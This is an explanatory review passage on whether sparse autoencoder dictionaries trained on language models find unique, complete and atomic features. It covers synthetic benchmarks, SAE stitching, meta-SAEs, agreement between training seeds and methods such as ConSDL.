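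The proof has a gap because it relies on the spark condition alone to show that the dictionary is unique, but that condition guarantees only that the codes are unique when the dictionary is known. Two perpendicular features that always occur together satisfy the condition, yet many other pairs of directions span the same plane. The theorem needs an additional assumption about how varied the data are. Two equally common features can also swap places without violating the order.

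One test planted 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and very unequal frequencies. The ordered SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.81 with the planted ones, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary SAE and about 0.5 for two Matryoshka designs. In another synthetic test, the ordered SAE was only about as consistent between runs as the other designs. Ordering may therefore help training find an answer that the data determine, but it cannot separate features when the data contain nothing to distinguish them.

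### Twelve months or one angle

Sometimes the experimenter knows everything about the data and the right units are still unclear. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, generate twelve on-off features, one for each month, as follows:

1. Choose a month $m$ and convert it to an angle, $\theta = 2\pi m/12$, plus a little random noise.
2. For each month $j$, compute the log-odds that it is on, $\ell_j = \beta\cos(\theta - 2\pi j/12) + b$.
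3. Switch each month on or off independently, with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\ell_j})$.

With the listed default settings, $\beta = 5$ and $b = -2$, an angle pointing at January turns January on 95% of the time. December and February are each on 91% of the time, November and March 62%, and October and April 12%. The remaining months are almost always off. About four months are on at once. The months correlate only because they share an angle.

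Prieto and colleagues then trained small autoencoders on the twelve features, using the same compressing design as Anders and colleagues. These are not SAEs. They play the part of the language model, which decides how to store its features before an SAE sees them. Each month $j$ has a direction $w_j$, and the network reconstructs its value from

$$\|w_j\|^2 f_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (w_j \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \text{bias}$$

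where $f_i$ is 1 if month $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. One version outputs this sum directly, and the other applies a ReLU.

The linear autoencoder projects the months onto their main directions of variation, so with two dimensions they form a circle. The ReLU autoencoder also arranges them in a circle when it has fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it places months that rarely occur together at opposite ends of a line, and the ReLU removes the negative interference. With twelve, each month has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The statistics of the months are the same every time, so the geometry depends on how many dimensions the network has.

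On the circle, the overlap between months is useful because January and February usually occur together. When February is on, its contribution to January's reconstruction is probably correct. The circle also needs smaller weights, so it is favoured by weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. In the linear solution, the squared lengths of the directions add up to the number of hidden dimensions, compared with about 12 when every month has a direction of length one.

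An SAE trained on the two-dimensional activations would not be able to reliably recover the individual months, because January and March together produce a vector in the same direction as February's and 1.73 times as long. Prieto and colleagues did not train SAEs on these data but suggest using their text-based version as a benchmark.

That version records which of 10,000 common words appear in each short stretch of Wikipedia text. A ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions again arranged the months in a circle along their two main directions, with "Christmas" near December. Yet a linear readout recovered the individual months with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Two dimensions would not allow this, so the arrangement also uses dimensions beyond the circle to keep the months separate.

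### Three criteria for a true unit

If the right unit is whatever the generating process used, there are two candidates in the synthetic months data: the angle and the individual months. The process first draws an angle and then switches on separate months. The angle explains why months occur together, but the network receives the months. A different process could produce the same patterns without an angle, for example by deciding each month in turn with probabilities that depend on the earlier ones, so the data alone would not show which process was real. The experimenters' intentions settle the question only if one accepts them as the standard, and whether to accept them was the dispute over the data of Anders and colleagues.

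One could instead choose the units that give a shorter description of the data. Garfinkle and Hillar analyse one version of this criterion, which is to choose the dictionary with the fewest active latents in total at a given accuracy. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a related criterion in an identifiability theorem for an unknown number of features. If each input contains only a few features and the data meet further conditions, the *minimal* set of features that can generate the data is identifiable. By that criterion, two features that always fire together in a fixed ratio would presumably count as one.

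For the synthetic months, the shortest description depends on the accuracy required. With the default settings, the plane of the circle accounts for about 65% of the months' variance, so two numbers give a fair approximation. Transmitting the exact pattern takes about 11.3 bits if each month is coded separately. Naming the central month first takes 3.6 bits, and specifying the individual months then takes about 4.4 more, for a total of 8. The shortest exact description therefore uses both the position on the circle and the separate months.

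Prieto and colleagues emphasise what a network computes with, and distinguish *presence-coding* features, such as whether a particular word occurs, from *value-coding* features, which carry a number such as an angle or a coordinate. To test value coding without correlations between inputs, they trained one network to add integers modulo 113 and another to give the compass direction between two US cities, using each pair of inputs at most once.

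The addition network represented integers by sines and cosines, which form circles, and the city network represented locations by map coordinates. Keeping only these parts of the embeddings, which removed over 90% of the dimensions, left accuracy at 94% for addition and 93% for cities. Removing these parts instead reduced accuracy to 3% and 22%. So these networks computed with angles and coordinates. The autoencoder for the months, by contrast, had to represent each month separately, and a circle in the activations is compatible with either an angle or a set of separate months.

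Such experiments provide stronger evidence for a subspace than for particular units within it. The addition network could use any rotated pair of axes for the same circle. A language model might use a separate unit for each month to predict "Christmas", but an angle to work out which month comes five months after October. The right choice of units would then depend on the task. The standard SAE loss does not depend on how later layers use the activation, so it cannot select units by their use.

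## Whether dictionaries trained on language models are unique, complete and atomic

Researchers can't score a dictionary against a language model's true features, but they can compare dictionaries with one another. If SAEs found canonical units, a wide enough SAE would leave nothing for a wider one to add, its latents would not break down into simpler ones, and a second training run would produce the same latents. SAEs have mostly failed these checks. The failures resemble those on planted data, but each could have another cause.

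### Adding latents from a wider SAE

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths, mainly eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Their method, *SAE stitching*, takes a latent from a wider SAE, along with that latent's encoder and decoder weights, and adds its contribution to a narrower SAE's reconstruction.

If adding a latent from the wider SAE to the narrower one lowers the squared error, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacks and is called a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represents that information, so the stitched SAE adds it twice, and the latent is called a *reconstruction latent*. Testing every combination would take too long, so each latent is classified by its highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the narrower SAE. A latent counts as novel if this similarity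 is below 0.7 on GPT-2, a threshold lowered to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs.

Of the 1,536 latents in the wider SAE, 657 had no close match in the narrower SAE, which has 768. Adding these latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The wider SAE's error is 18% lower than the narrower one's, so these latents account for about half of the difference. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest neighbours in the narrower SAE have a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.3. When it fires, the narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's is 0.29 higher.

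Reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked latents from the two SAEs if their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. The swaps almost always lowered L0. Their effect on error is less certain, because error fell on average in the main results but generally rose according to the caption of an appendix figure.

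On planted data, a dictionary with too few latents also misses features. Chance differences between training runs explain little of the GPT-2 result. When the team compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so about 6% would count as novel without any change in width. Between SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, the novel share was 43%.

Some latents counted as novel may not represent new features. A latent that combines three perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel even if the narrower SAE already has all three. An added latent that partly repeats existing ones could also lower the error by offsetting the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

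The result also doesn't rule out a complete dictionary at some greater width. Doubling the width from 768 reduced the error by 18%, while doubling it from 49,152 reduced it by only 6%. Leask and colleagues did not test very large SAEs, and even in those, a further fall in error could come from finer tiling instead of new features.

### Breaking latents into parts

To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are another SAE's decoder directions instead of a language model's activations. If a latent's direction is a sparse sum of simpler directions, a meta-SAE should find them. They trained theirs on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 *meta-latents*, with an average of four active on each direction, and explained 55% of the variance in these directions.

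Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent's components included meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. The Android latent's components included meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

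GPT-4o-mini, a language model, then picked each latent out of five options, using descriptions of its meta-latents. It was right in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% by chance. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of narrower SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with that of the closest latent from such an SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. Latents in the wide SAE therefore look like combinations of latents in a narrow one, much as "blue square" combines a colour and a shape. Absorption could also explain some of the meta-latents, such as the one for words starting with E.

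But the language model itself may store related concepts in similar directions. If its direction for Einstein is close to its directions for scientists and Germany, even a perfectly atomic latent for Einstein would split in the same way. Most planted datasets avoid this problem by using random directions.

The decoder directions clearly share structure, because the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain less than a tenth of the variance of random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, well below the 55% explained here. But this doesn't settle whether the latents are atomic, since the other 45% could come from a poor fit or from something specific to each latent, such as a component for Einstein alone. Interventions would be better evidence, like the one on the latent for "short" in Gemma-2-2b, where the model's answer depended on the letter direction inside a word's latent.

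### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, varying only the random *seed* that set their starting weights. They matched the latents of each pair of SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

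Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly with more runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Training runs shared fewer latents when the SAEs were wider or had more active latents, and shared more when training lasted longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK SAEs did.

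Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied the same problem in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using 96 runs of a TopK SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one run, they counted how many other runs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call a latent *stable* if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares SAE types at similar sparsity. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several L0 settings.

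| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 SAE was the most reproducible but had the worst reconstruction. For TopK SAEs, raising L0 from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%.

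These percentages depend partly on the definition of a match. Leask and colleagues used a test that ignores encoders and found 94% agreement for SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose required both encoders and decoders to agree. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity to the closest latent, the share of latents with a similarity above 0.7, and a stricter share that also checks encoders. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cosine threshold, the stable share fell for every SAE type, but L1 SAEs remained the most stable. The cutoff isn't wholly arbitrary, since Paulo and Belrose found that most similarities were either clearly high or clearly low.

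### Why the runs disagree

L0 has a similar effect in planted data, where setting it above the true value lets many dictionaries fit equally well. A lower L0 isn't necessarily better, though, because separate runs could agree on the same merged latents.

Rare features could also explain the unstable latents, which fired on 0.18% of tokens on average in the GPT-2 runs, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. If an SAE has too few latents for all the rare features, each run may learn a different subset of them. The latents found in only one run would then be real features, and any single dictionary would be incomplete.

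Some unshared latents have clear meanings. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another run, with an alignment of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer, often non-English, words. However, a clear description is weak evidence that a latent is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, although few latents were stable. Rarity can't fully explain why latents are unshared, because many unshared latents on Pythia fired more often than shared ones.

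Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason runs disagree, because absorption gets worse with longer training while agreement between runs improves. They blame the many local minima in the training loss. Longer training helps only up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased it from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

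The unstable latents also contribute less to reconstruction and next-word prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents degraded both much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower firing rate.

Although the individual directions differ between training runs, together they cover much the same region of GPT-2's activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that runs often produce different axes for the same region. But the region has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, which is too large for the overlap to identify any particular shared structure.

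They tested their explanation on planted data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs recovered the plane better than they recovered the individual features in it.

A different choice of axes within the plane can't fully explain that figure. If a run has four latents spread evenly around a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so its cosine with that latent is at least 0.71, which counts as a match. So either many of the latents pointed partly out of the plane, or the runs placed too few latents in it to cover every direction.

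### Agreement on a given manifold

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives the strongest argument against the claim that SAEs find nothing in common. If a concept lies on a manifold, different sets of latents can represent it equally well, so SAEs might learn different latents but still capture the same shape.

Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. They used *optimal transport*, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is smallest. Decoder directions matched poorly across designs, and latent values on random inputs matched only slightly better. But on inputs from a single known manifold, the latent values aligned strongly. They conclude that SAEs preserve the manifold's geometry but not the individual latents.

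This comparison used different SAE designs, not different seeds, so it doesn't directly explain the 30% figure. The researchers also had to choose the manifolds in advance. Strong alignment may be nearly inevitable because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. If the prompts differ mainly in temperature, any accurate SAE's latent values must vary with temperature. A useful control would be an arbitrary set of inputs that vary just as little. Without that control, the result shows that a description of the whole manifold would carry over from one SAE to another, but it doesn't show that the manifold is the model's own unit.

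Different tilings of a simple circle also cannot explain much disagreement between seeds, because four or more evenly spaced latents per run would match at the 0.7 threshold, as in the planted plane. In three dimensions, with one latent at each end of each axis, the best match for a rotated latent can be as low as 0.58, so tiling could cause instability for manifolds that fill three or more dimensions.

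### More consistent dictionaries

Disagreement between runs doesn't always mean that the data allow several answers. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted between 3,072 and 12,288 independently firing features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the planted features when there were 3,072 of them, but 0.18 when there were 12,288.

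The paper's method, ConSDL, recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 versions of the data, including those with very unequal feature frequencies. So the ordinary SAEs failed even though the data contained enough information to identify the features and had no correlation, hierarchy or curved features.

ConSDL has no encoder. For each activation $x$, it searches for the non-negative latent values $f$ that minimise

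$$\tfrac12\|x - W_{\text{dec}}f - b_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$$

It then keeps the selected latents but recalculates their strengths without the L1 penalty. Finally, it updates the dictionary to reduce the error. An extra penalty discourages latents that are active on the same input from having very similar directions.

Choi and colleagues then trained ConSDL and six kinds of SAE on two small language models and two vision models, with three seeds each. ConSDL's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between runs, and the values of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 1.9% and 13.3% higher than those of the best SAE on each measure. ConSDL therefore mostly improved the consistency of when and how strongly latents fire, as expected given that it replaces the encoder.

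Without the penalty on similar directions, agreement between directions was higher in both models where this was tried (0.85 instead of 0.78 for the vision model CLIP), but thousands of latents were duplicates. The penalty could also cause problems if a language model stores related features in similar directions and uses them together, because it would push their latents apart.

ConSDL's latents still depend on dictionary width. In CLIP, a dictionary with 3,072 latents had one for golden retrievers, while a dictionary with 12,288 had six related ones for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. In the same example, L1 and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same retriever latent at both widths. The wider dictionaries also had a higher L0, so width may not be the only reason for the finer detail. Even so, ConSDL has not found a single set of atomic features, because its latents are consistent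 at one width but more detailed at another.

Other methods improve consistency without replacing the encoder. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal one, which made both L1 and TopK SAEs more consistent across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, which is more informative than its stability, since its latents were selected to be stable. Some latents became less like those in other runs during this training, so directions that are hard to reproduce may still help reconstruction.

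None of these results establishes consistency at large scale. Choi and colleagues used activations with only 768 dimensions and did not test models with billions of parameters.

### Whether interpretability needs canonical units

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task, while other researchers look for different ways to find canonical units. When they probed with a single latent for properties such as a text's language or sentiment, the best width varied with the dataset. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE's latents as one useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a universal list of the features a model uses.

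Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that this gives up too early. They argue that agreement between runs should be a basic requirement. Without it, researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch, and a discovery about one latent may be an accident of one run. They also argue that steering a model or deleting knowledge through a latent assumes that the latent is well defined.

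They report an average cosine of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs trained on language models, as evidence that good agreement is achievable. The average could be this high even if many latents were not shared. If half the latents matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold.

Consistency also seems to make little difference to some practical tasks. In Choi and colleagues' tests, ConSDL was more consistent than ordinary SAEs but about as good at identifying labelled concepts from one or five latents. For probing, it may be enough to choose a dictionary that performs well.

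Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. A dictionary that works well for probing would not be enough for this, because it could be missing a feature involved in lying.
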